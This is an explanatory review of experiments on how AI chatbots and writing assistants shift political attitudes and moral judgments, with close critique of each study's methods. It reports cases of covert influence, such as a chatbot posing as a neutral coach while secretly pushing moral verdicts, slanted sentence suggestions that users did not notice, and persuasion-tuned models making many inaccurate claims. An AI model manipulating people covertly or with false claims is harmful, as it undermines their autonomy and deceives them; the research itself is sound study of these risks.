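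The researchers showed with simulated data that this method detects small lasting effects more easily, but it tracks everyone whose views changed, whatever the reason. A participant who moved toward Harris because writing about abortion had clarified her thoughts would count as lastingly persuaded if she stayed there. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but they consider such outside causes unlikely to matter because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. "About a third persisted" is therefore a reasonable estimate for people whose views had moved, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbots still caused a difference between the two groups after six weeks.

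### Influence without an argument

In all these experiments, a chatbot openly argued for a position. Writing assistants can influence people less visibly, by suggesting how to finish a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned toward that answer, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

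Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this to other public issues, such as the death penalty, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and telling others afterwards did not reduce the shift. Participants who read similar suggestions as ordinary text moved less, so exposure to the content cannot explain the whole effect.

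One possible explanation is that people partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. If so, AI can change attitudes without changing factual beliefs or getting anyone to weigh evidence. This is still a change of attitude, though. Someone who has just accepted three suggestions against the death penalty may oppose it a little more without caring any more or less about justice or mercy.

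An AI assistant's slant seems to affect people's political attitudes more than its help does. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to improve the tone of divisive political conversations. The partners of people who used it reported better conversations, but neither person's policy positions changed.

Suspicion does protect people in some settings. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and those who believed it was politically biased were harder to persuade. A warning may help people resist what they recognize as an argument, but it is less useful when AI finishes their sentence and they take the words to be their own.

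### Corrected facts and unmoved attitudes

Older research without AI suggests that correcting people's factual beliefs often doesn't change their attitudes. Most Americans overestimate the number of immigrants in the country, and those who overestimate it more tend to like immigrants less. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin report seven survey experiments, conducted over eleven years, that tested whether learning the correct figure changes people's attitudes. Participants who received the figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes toward immigration hardly changed. They suggest that the attitude may cause the misperception, in which case correcting the misperception wouldn't change the attitude.

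Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) found much the same for attitudes to candidates in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* During the 2016 campaign, they showed people a misleading claim by Trump about rising crime, and some also saw a correction based on official statistics. The correction made beliefs about crime more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change how favourably people regarded him. A second experiment, on a claim about unemployment, gave the same result.

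These findings are consistent with the expectancy-value model, in which a belief can change an attitude only if the person cares about what the belief concerns. If the nurse with the long commute learned that her country has fewer petrol stations than she thought, her view of the carbon tax would not change. A Trump supporter may likewise consider crime statistics irrelevant, or expect every politician to exaggerate.

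Lin and his co-authors' chatbots had an advantage over these corrections because they could choose the facts that best supported a candidate, while Hopkins, Sides and Citrin gave everyone one number and left them to draw the conclusion. A complete argument seems to matter more than conversation. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 participants, using written messages and no dialogue. Persuasive messages from a language model shifted attitudes even on polarized policies, including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

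The studies of corrected facts also expose a gap in the election experiments. After the conversation, Lin and his co-authors asked people about candidates, voting, their feelings toward the parties or their voters, trust in AI, how well the chatbot had answered and how much they had learned. They did not ask whether people now believed the particular facts the chatbot had cited. Because chatbots were less persuasive without facts, it is plausible to infer that changed beliefs moved the votes, but the experiments did not measure those beliefs.

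### What fixed values would predict

If a conversation with a chatbot leaves people's values unchanged, a values questionnaire completed before and after should show no difference between people who had the conversation and people who didn't. The chatbot should persuade people only when it can connect a candidate or policy to something they already care about. The same fact should also move people with different values by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

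In the Polish experiment, researchers instructed some chatbots to ignore what the person had written and make a case aimed at voters in general, and these chatbots were not detectably less persuasive than the others. The result is consistent with the theory that each person's existing concerns decide the outcome, but doesn't support it, because a general appeal to prosperity, security and competent government already touches goals that most Poles share.

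The other predictions remain untested because these experiments did not set out to measure values. According to the supplement, the American participants rated their conservatism, their belief in God, and how important their political attitudes were to their identity, but only before the conversation. None of the four experiments lists a values questionnaire among its outcomes, so the lack of a reported change is not evidence that values stayed the same.

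These experiments came closest to measuring something deeper when they asked how warmly people felt toward each side. In the United States, those feelings did not differ between the groups, even though candidate preference did. In Canada, people who had talked to a party's advocate felt warmer toward that party than people who had talked to its opponent's, by 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives. In Poland, the question was about the candidates' voters, and the differences were 5.1 points for Trzaskowski's and 4.5 for Nawrocki's. A conversation about a politician's policies had changed how Poles felt about the people who vote for him. Warmth toward fellow citizens is still an attitude in the strict sense, but measuring only candidate preference would miss a change in it.

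## Facts compared with emotional and moral appeals

A campaigner who wants the nurse to vote for the carbon tax could show her figures on the rebate, tell her about a family whose house flooded, or argue that a patriot should want the country to burn less foreign oil. If AI persuades mainly by changing factual beliefs, the figures should work best. If it can also influence feelings or values directly, the story and the moral argument might work just as well. Researchers have compared such appeals by instructing language models to use different ones and measuring how much each persuades people.

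### Eight instructions for the same task

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest comparison. Its three experiments involved 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed one issue with a model for an average of nine minutes, and the researchers compared their agreement with a position on that issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the agreement of a control group.

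Each conversation used one of eight instructions for the model, chosen at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible, and people in those conversations moved 8.3 points further than the control group. The table compares the other seven instructions with this one.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Factual claims per conversation, third experiment |
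|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the British Parliament | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | 0.0 | 6.9 |
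| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | (baseline) | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the listener's core moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The effects are averages across all three experiments. The claim counts come from the third, which used only commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Chance could explain the results for social norms and storytelling, but is unlikely to explain the other five.

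Focusing on information was the most persuasive strategy. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which rely most on the listener's own values and views, were the least persuasive, but the gaps were modest. Moral reframing moved people roughly 7.6 points further than the control group, and deep canvassing roughly 6.8. A model told to concentrate on facts was about a quarter more persuasive than one given no particular instruction. Still, an appeal with few facts can change an attitude.

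A poor result for moral reframing would be weak evidence against it if the models had not followed the instruction to use it. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the conversations for each strategy. Every group of conversations scored highest on the strategy in its own instructions. The researchers did not compare these grades with human ones, and they advise readers not to rely heavily on them.

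### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and checked a sample of its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 and a wide margin of error, from 0.09 to 0.99. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. When the researchers trained models to choose more persuasive replies, the training that worked best also produced more claims.

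At 0.3 points each, the two factual claims in a typical moral conversation would explain only about 0.6 points of its effect, so the rest must have other causes. An argument can persuade without making checkable claims, for example by reminding people of a consideration they had overlooked. Some of the shift may also be a demand effect, since the model was openly arguing for one side.

The number of claims doesn't explain all the differences between strategies either. In the third experiment, models that appealed to social norms made almost three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, yet they were slightly less persuasive. Many of those claims were presumably about how many people support a policy. Under the expectancy-value model, these would carry less weight than claims about a policy's effects, because the popularity of a tax is not a reason to expect anything good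 from it.

A later set of experiments tested the role of information by restricting how much a model could write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including former world debating champions. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited one version of the AI to human length and speed. That version made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

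Shorter messages contain less of everything, so this result alone doesn't show that facts in particular made the difference. But under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. The restriction seems to have reduced how informative the AI appeared more than how warm it appeared.

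Persuasive information need not be true. In the 2025 experiments, a second model with access to web search judged 81 per cent of all claims to be accurate, but the share fell when models concentrated on facts. It fell from 78 to 62 per cent for OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 73 to 45 per cent for Grok-3. The researchers also selected the combinations of model, training and instruction that they expected to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate.

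Falsehoods might make such conversations persuasive, or they might just be a by-product of producing so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. When they told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their comparison across all conditions is stronger evidence, because inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect after accounting for the total number of claims.

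Participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues found that people also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Taking the evidence away

*Just the facts* took the opposite approach and removed the evidence. GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories with 1,297 participants in eight versions of the debunking dialogue. Most of the changes made little difference. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told people that it aimed to change their minds or asked them to debate it, when it kept its replies short, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade.

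Belief fell in every version of the experiment except the one in which the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. Among the AI's tactics, only those based on reasoning could statistically account for the change in belief. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views also changed their minds more.

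Political attitudes depend less on evidence. Lin and his co-authors' chatbots still persuaded people without facts, though less, and the British participants moved by about seven points in conversations that contained about two claims. This is probably because people were rating different things. Someone who hears no evidence against a conspiracy theory has little reason to doubt it, but a chatbot can change how a person weighs a policy's consequences without proving anything. The instructions also differed in strictness, since a model told to appeal to moral values can still mention facts.

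### Arguing from the listener's own values

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position from values the listener already holds. Environmentalists often defend a carbon tax as fair to future generations. That argument may not appeal to a man whose strongest moral concern is loyalty to his country, but he might listen to the argument that the tax would make the country less dependent on foreign oil.

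In the expectancy-value model, this argument adds to his table the belief that the tax would serve a goal he already has. An appeal can therefore use moral language throughout and still work by changing a factual belief.

The most detailed test of such an appeal by AI concerns transgender rights. In November 2024, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to talk with GPT-4o or to have no conversation (*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, 2026). Everyone first completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American progressives tend to stress the first two, while conservatives often prioritize the other three.

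The researchers gave the chatbot each person's scores and told it to fit its arguments to them, a technique they call *moral matching*. Over about six exchanges, it asked for the person's views, expressed respect for their values, used those values to argue for transgender rights, and ended by suggesting some action. For example, it might cite the American Medical Association to someone who valued authority, or tell someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender son or daughter.

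Immediately after talking with the chatbot, people supported transgender rights more than those who hadn't talked with it. The gains were small by the usual rule of thumb, ranging from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the measure and statistical method. Participants felt 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement with statements about equal rights rose least, by about 0.1 standard deviations.

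Willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition, rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot's closing suggestion may have contributed. In one published conversation, it asks whether the participant might contact lawmakers or join an advocacy group, and the participant agrees. People who have just agreed to act may feel obliged to answer consistently on a questionnaire a minute later.

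A week later, the gains had shrunk on most measures. Warmth was between 1.6 and 3.8 points higher than in the control group, depending on the method. After the researchers adjusted for dropout and the number of tests, no measure showed a clear effect. Fewer than half of the participants came back, so the follow-up could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

Dropout also weakens the evidence for an immediate effect. During the first survey, 12.2 per cent of the people assigned to the chatbot left, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group, which had less to do. If those who left were mainly people who disliked being lectured about transgender rights, the remaining group would look more favourable even if nobody had changed their mind. The gains remained after the standard statistical corrections. But when the researchers made the extreme assumption that the dropouts were as unfavourable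 to their conclusion as possible, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero.

### Did the matching matter?

Crabtree and colleagues had no group that heard arguments unrelated to its values. The comparison with people who had no conversation therefore measures the combined effect of having a conversation and hearing arguments related to one's values. Any friendly conversation in favour of transgender rights might have produced some or all of that effect.

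The transcripts also show that the chatbot often failed to match its arguments to the participant. According to ratings by another AI model, it stressed fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, regardless of the participant's priorities. It used both of the participant's two most important moral concerns in 36 per cent of conversations, one of them in 48 per cent, and neither in 16 per cent.

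The researchers used this unevenness to test whether matching helped. Immediately after the conversation, participants whose two main moral concerns both came up in it felt 4.8 points warmer toward transgender people than those whose main concerns were both absent, after adjusting for earlier warmth, ideology and other differences. A week later, the difference was no longer detectable. Because the chatbot nearly always argued from fairness, well-matched participants were likely to be people who already cared about fairness, and they may respond better to an argument for equal rights for reasons the adjustments missed. Participants who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority changed their attitudes less. Moral reframing is meant to reach these people, but they seldom received a strong form of it.

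The British experiments come closer to a fair test because they assigned strategies at random and included ordinary persuasion among the alternatives. Moral reframing did slightly worse there. However, those models had to infer a person's values from the conversation and a little background, whereas Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot had questionnaire scores. Neither study randomly assigned people to receive arguments that did or didn't fit their measured values.

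### One value and two opposite conclusions

A smaller study shows that the same value can be used to argue for opposite conclusions. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, recruited 514 Americans and analysed the 336 who completed a conversation about defence spending. One chatbot argued for lower spending and another for higher spending. Both had instructions to appeal to fiscal conservatism, the wish for careful use of public money, without naming it. The first cited waste and deficits, and the second defended essential spending against excessive cuts. A third chatbot stayed neutral.

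On an eight-point scale, average support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points among people who talked with the first chatbot, rose by 0.18 among those who talked with the second, and fell by 0.25 among those who talked with the neutral one. Only the second chatbot, which argued for higher spending, had a detectable effect compared with the neutral one. The study can't show that the appeal to fiscal conservatism caused this effect, because both partisan chatbots were also instructed to be persuasive, and no chatbot argued for a position without that appeal.

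Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values conflict with a chatbot's message move further away from it, but their figures give this little support. Of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for lower spending, 12 ended up wanting more, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral chatbot. Among liberals who heard the case for higher spending, 11 per cent moved in the opposite direction, slightly fewer than the 13 per cent who did so after a neutral conversation. About half of these liberals didn't change their answer, which is resistance but not backfire. Wise and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

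### Using a value and changing it

All these appeals use values, which is different from changing them. A chatbot that defends transgender rights by praising families who stick together relies on the listener valuing loyalty. If the conversation made the listener care less about loyalty, the argument would become less persuasive. Moral reframing works best when the person keeps the value and sees a new way to serve it.

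The defence study offers weak evidence that this is what happened. Someone who came to care more about careful public spending should want to spend less on other things too. The researchers asked about schools, science, crime prevention, national security and the environment, and found no significant differences between the three groups. But with only 336 participants, they could have missed small differences, and people who value thrift can still want to protect a favourite programme.

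Crabtree and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire only before the conversation, to guide the chatbot, so their data can't rule out a change in values. Repeating it afterward would have tested this more directly. A chatbot that keeps returning to fairness, even with people who care more about authority or purity, might make fairness seem more important to them for a while. It might equally have appealed to a concern for fairness they already had, since people can hold a value without ranking it first.

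The British experiments have the same gap as the election experiments, since their main outcome was agreement with policies.

### Does text favour facts?

The poor results for storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing may be due more to an AI delivering them than to the appeals themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say that they tested these strategies only as current AI carries them out, and that people may regard an AI as less empathic than a human.

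There are good reasons to expect language models to do worse than people at storytelling and deep canvassing. The storytelling instruction asked models to share personal experiences, which they don't have. A mother who talks about her transgender son at someone's door is describing her own life, and the listener can see her face. Deep canvassing also takes time, because the canvasser listens before arguing. In a conversation of about seven turns, a model that uses the first few to ask questions has fewer left to persuade. Human canvassers have done much better with the method. Crabtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

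The 2026 experiments separate some of these explanations because they included human persuaders. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Machine delivery therefore doesn't fully explain why such appeals are weak in text.

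However, the humans chose their own strategies and described them afterwards, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment. They were also typing to strangers who could not see or hear them. This was true even of the professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. People who talked to the canvassers moved 6.9 points further than the control group, and those who talked to the AI moved nearly 6 points further still.

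The ranking of appeals may also depend on the outcome measured. These studies mostly compared attitudes minutes after a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. To find out how much the medium matters, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive the same appeals from the same canvassers either by text or in person.

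## The case that AI can change moral values

None of the experiments on elections, policies and prejudice measured people's values after the conversation. In three experiments from 2026, researchers came closer by asking people which acts are wrong, examining how people decide that an act is wrong, or asking people what matters to them in life.

Krügel and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, reported that ChatGPT contradicted itself on moral questions and that its advice influenced people anyway. The advice also changes as companies update their models. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two of the best-known ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more focused on an act's overall results, from one version to the next.

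A person can follow a chatbot's advice on one dilemma without changing how they think about morality in general. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, recommended testing whether people who receive such advice over many dilemmas eventually adopt the adviser's moral outlook.

### Verdicts on minor wrongs

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Each participant read eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved.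 After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act itself, with secret instructions to change the participant's first rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot tried to make them more lenient, and if they had rated it below 5, it tried to make them stricter. After a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It posed as a neutral coach and never revealed which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, a chatbot built on the same model, ByteDance's Doubao, chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants spoke in Chinese, and to help them speak freely, the experimenter told them that he or she could not understand the language.

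Forty-seven people rated the acts again two weeks later. The chatbot had argued for both leniency and strictness with 26 of them. When it had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 right after the conversation and to 6.97 two weeks later. When it had argued for strictness, their average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Their ratings of the acts they had not discussed stayed at about 5.4 throughout. Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations can lastingly change core moral values, and that the effect grows with time.

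The reported immediate effects were d = 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness, which would normally count as medium to large and very large, respectively. But ratings that all start high or all start low cannot vary much, and low variation makes d larger. On the nine-point scale, the chatbot made people about 0.4 points more lenient or 1.25 points stricter.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that the influence went unnoticed, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can enjoy both conversations and still notice that one chatbot kept making excuses for the manager. The researchers do not report asking participants whether they had noticed anything.

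### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot nearly always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings tend to move in those directions even without persuasion, a drift statisticians call *regression to the mean*. A single rating depends partly on a person's mood, how they picture the scene, and whether they press the wrong key. Someone who rated an act 8 may well have been harsher than usual that day, and the cause will often be gone two weeks later.

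Its size depends on the test-retest correlation, r, which shows how closely people's second answers follow their first. A value of 1 means that everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answer is no guide to the second. If the average and the spread of the ratings stay the same, then

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

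Teng and colleagues do not report this correlation for their eight acts, but another study suggests a plausible value. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judge them again six to eight days later. The two sets of judgments correlated at 0.66 overall and at 0.55 to 0.74 for individual dilemmas.

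Suppose the correlation was also 0.66 in Hong Kong. A reasonable figure for the average rating is 5.4, the rating of the acts that participants did not discuss, because nobody had selected those acts for their high or low ratings. An act first rated 7.49 should then receive 5.4 + 0.66 × (7.49 − 5.4) = 6.78 two weeks later, even if no chatbot had mentioned it. The table also shows the result for a correlation of 0.8, which would mean that moral ratings were more stable.

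| What the chatbot argued for | First rating | Expected without persuasion, r = 0.66 | Expected without persuasion, r = 0.8 | Actual rating after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 7.49 | 6.78 | 7.07 | 6.97 |
| Strictness | 3.19 | 3.94 | 3.63 | 4.67 |

With the lower correlation, regression to the mean alone would have reduced the high ratings by more than they fell. With the higher one, it would still explain about four-fifths of the fall. The result is similar for the larger group of 47, all of whom had heard arguments for leniency. Their ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.81. The formula predicts a fall to 6.83 if r is 0.66 and the mean is 5.58, which was the average rating for the acts this group did not discuss.

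Regression to the mean explains less of the move toward strictness, accounting for about half of the rise at the lower correlation and 30 per cent at the higher. It also doesn't explain the changes straight after the conversation well, because people can remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier and are unlikely to drift from it by chance.

The steady average for the undiscussed acts is not conclusive, because it combines high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up, and these changes cancel out. The researchers' "persuasion index" has the same weakness. It counted movement in the chatbot's direction for the discussed acts, which was almost always toward the middle of the scale, but only the net rise or fall for the undiscussed acts.

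Teng and colleagues examined this problem in their supplement. They split the undiscussed acts into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5, which makes the comparison much fairer. Over the five-minute conversation, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change moved significantly. This is good evidence that the chatbot influenced people's verdicts at the time.

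The researchers also compared ratings given just after the conversation with those given two weeks later. The high ratings of undiscussed acts fell, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. The researchers interpret this as lasting persuasion, but the same pattern would mean that the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts was closing. A better test would compare each group's first rating with its rating two weeks later, which the supplement does not do. The experiment, with a sample of 26, therefore supports an immediate change of verdict in both directions and perhaps a lasting one toward strictness.

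### Rules or outcomes

A chatbot would have a much wider influence if it changed how someone reaches moral verdicts than if it changed a single verdict. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested for this wider influence with two versions of GPT-4o. One applied deontology, the rule-based view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other applied utilitarianism, which judges acts by their outcomes.

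Participants first judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, a computer assigned them to one of the two models, and they discussed all twenty dilemmas with it and gave their own verdict after each one. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers recruited 160 people but analysed only 124, mainly because 34 missed at least one session. Each person averaged about 49 exchanges with the model, or two or three per dilemma.

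The researchers scored the answers with a method called *process dissociation*, which needs two versions of every dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. A rule against harming people counts against swerving, while the number of lives counts in favour, so the two ways of thinking conflict. In the other version, the driver would swerve into a group of children, so both ways of thinking count against it.

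From the proportion of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harmful act, researchers calculate two scores:

U = P(reject, no conflict) − P(reject, conflict)

D = P(reject, conflict) ÷ (1 − U)

U estimates how often outcomes decide a person's answer. D estimates how often the person rejects the harm when outcomes do not decide it.

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject the harm in four of the ten conflict dilemmas. A simple count would treat them as equally utilitarian. But Anna rejects it in all ten of the other dilemmas, while Ben rejects it in only five. Anna's U is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1.0. Ben's U is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and his D is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. Anna pays attention to results, and whenever they don't settle the question she refuses to do harm. Ben is less concerned about either. (If U is exactly 1, the second formula divides by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had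 to leave out one participant who gave only utilitarian answers.)

The next table gives the average scores after standardization, with zero close to the average across all three sessions.

| Model | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | D (rejecting harm) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | U (weighing outcomes) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | D (rejecting harm) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
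| Outcome-based | U (weighing outcomes) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised the score that matched its own principles and had no detectable effect on the other score. Right after the discussions, the gap between the two groups was d = 0.90 for rejecting harm and 0.98 for weighing outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay and think participants had internalized the arguments, although the gap in rejecting harm shrank by about two-fifths.

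This first study had no control group that discussed the dilemmas with a neutral model or judged them alone each time. The difference between the two groups is still sound evidence, because anything that affected both equally, such as practice, would cancel out. But as in the election experiments, the difference combines the effects of two models influencing people in opposite directions, so it doesn't show how much each model contributed.

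The follow-up reused the same twenty dilemmas, which is a bigger problem for the researchers' interpretation. They waited two weeks partly so that memories would fade, but a participant who had talked through the car accident and decided that the driver should swerve could easily remember that decision without having learned to weigh outcomes in other situations. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have tested whether participants applied the same reasoning more widely.

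The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, gave nine of the ten dilemma pairs to 1,010 people and compared the scores from one half of the dilemmas with those from the other half. Reliability was about 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 is perfect consistency. They conclude that the method measures an individual's moral outlook poorly, but they accept that errors can cancel out in group averages. Random errors also would not make two randomly assigned groups differ as much as these did.

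A high D score can also reflect general disapproval rather than a moral rule. If someone rejects the harm in seven out of ten dilemmas of each kind, U is 0 and D is 0.7. If they then become more disapproving in general and reject nine of each kind, D rises to 0.9, even though they may not have adopted any rule. Some people also read the dilemmas in ways the designers did not intend. More than a quarter of Kunnari and colleagues' sample accepted torture to prevent a bombing that would only damage property, perhaps because they pictured something worse.

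### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues filled some of these gaps in a second study, which randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the rule-based model, discuss them with the outcome-based model, or judge them alone. Straight after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based model scored higher on rejecting harm (d = 0.77) and lower on weighing outcomes (d = −0.75) than people who had judged the dilemmas alone. Those who had talked to the outcome-based model scored higher than the same group on weighing outcomes (d = 0.67).

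Participants then gave their opinion of eleven policies their local government might introduce, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The models were set up to discuss the dilemmas and did not argue for or against any of these policies. If the conversations changed participants' opinions of the policies, their effect would extend beyond the dilemmas.

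The researchers estimated this with a *mediation analysis*. They measured how much the rule-based model raised D and how strongly D was associated with opposition to each policy, then multiplied the two to get an indirect effect. The effect was about half a point less support for legal abortion on a seven-point scale, and about a fifth of a point less for enforced quarantine. It was negative for all eleven voting intentions and statistically significant for ten of the eleven ratings of agreement. The outcome-based model had no significant indirect effect on any policy. The researchers had predicted this, because people who judge a policy by its results can disagree about what the results will be.

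Random assignment supports only the first of the two steps, because the link between D and opposition to a policy is a correlation, and something else could cause both. Religious belief, for instance, might lead a person to reject harm in the dilemmas and also to oppose abortion. The main article reports only the indirect effects, which can appear even when the groups do not differ in their average opinion of a policy.

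The policy results are also odd as evidence of a new moral outlook. Participants with higher D scores were less supportive of torture and the death penalty, but also of legal abortion, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination, a combination few Americans hold. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in rules are wary of taking part in anything that might do harm, and so prefer to leave the law as it is. Participants may instead have got used to saying no after twenty conversations with a model that tended to advise against acting. All eleven proposals were for new policies. Asking some people whether to keep the present law would have helped separate the two explanations, because those who wanted to avoid change would have said yes and those who had got used to disapproving would have said no.

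### A shift in priorities without persuasion

A questionnaire about values avoids many of these difficulties because respondents do not have to judge any case. Rahman and colleagues used Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire in their experiment on giving advice. Some participants discussed the second of three dilemmas with a model that made no recommendation, while others read a fixed text.

Each dilemma set a person's own interests against obligations to others. One person had been offered a better job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived. An 18-year-old man wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away but was the main caregiver for a disabled younger sibling. Every conversation began with the participant asking what was worth considering.

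To avoid repeating questions, the researchers divided the questionnaire's 57 portraits into three sets, one for each dilemma. Each set had one portrait for each of Schwartz's nineteen values. In each set, seven portraits concern personal goals, such as success, pleasure and independence, and ten concern social goals, such as caring for others, tradition and security. The other two, for humility and "face", count toward neither group.

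The main score is the average of the seven personal ratings minus the average of the ten social ratings. Suppose a woman's seven personal ratings add up to 27 and her ten social ratings to 41. Her score is 27/7 − 41/10, or about −0.24, so she leans slightly toward social goals. If she later rates two personal portraits one step higher and changes nothing else, her score becomes 29/7 − 41/10, or about +0.04.

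Participants began, on average, on the social side of zero, and the groups that talked with a model moved to the personal side. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, they shifted by at most about half a standard deviation, as if each person had rated two or three of the seven personal portraits one step higher. Earlier experiments without AI, which openly targeted particular values, had effects of about the same size.

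To score the four larger groups of values separately, researchers also have to correct for people who rate everything highly. Following Schwartz, they subtract each person's average rating across all nineteen portraits. The result measures how important a value is to that person compared with their other values. In the experiment, nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement (achievement and power), which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the comparison group.

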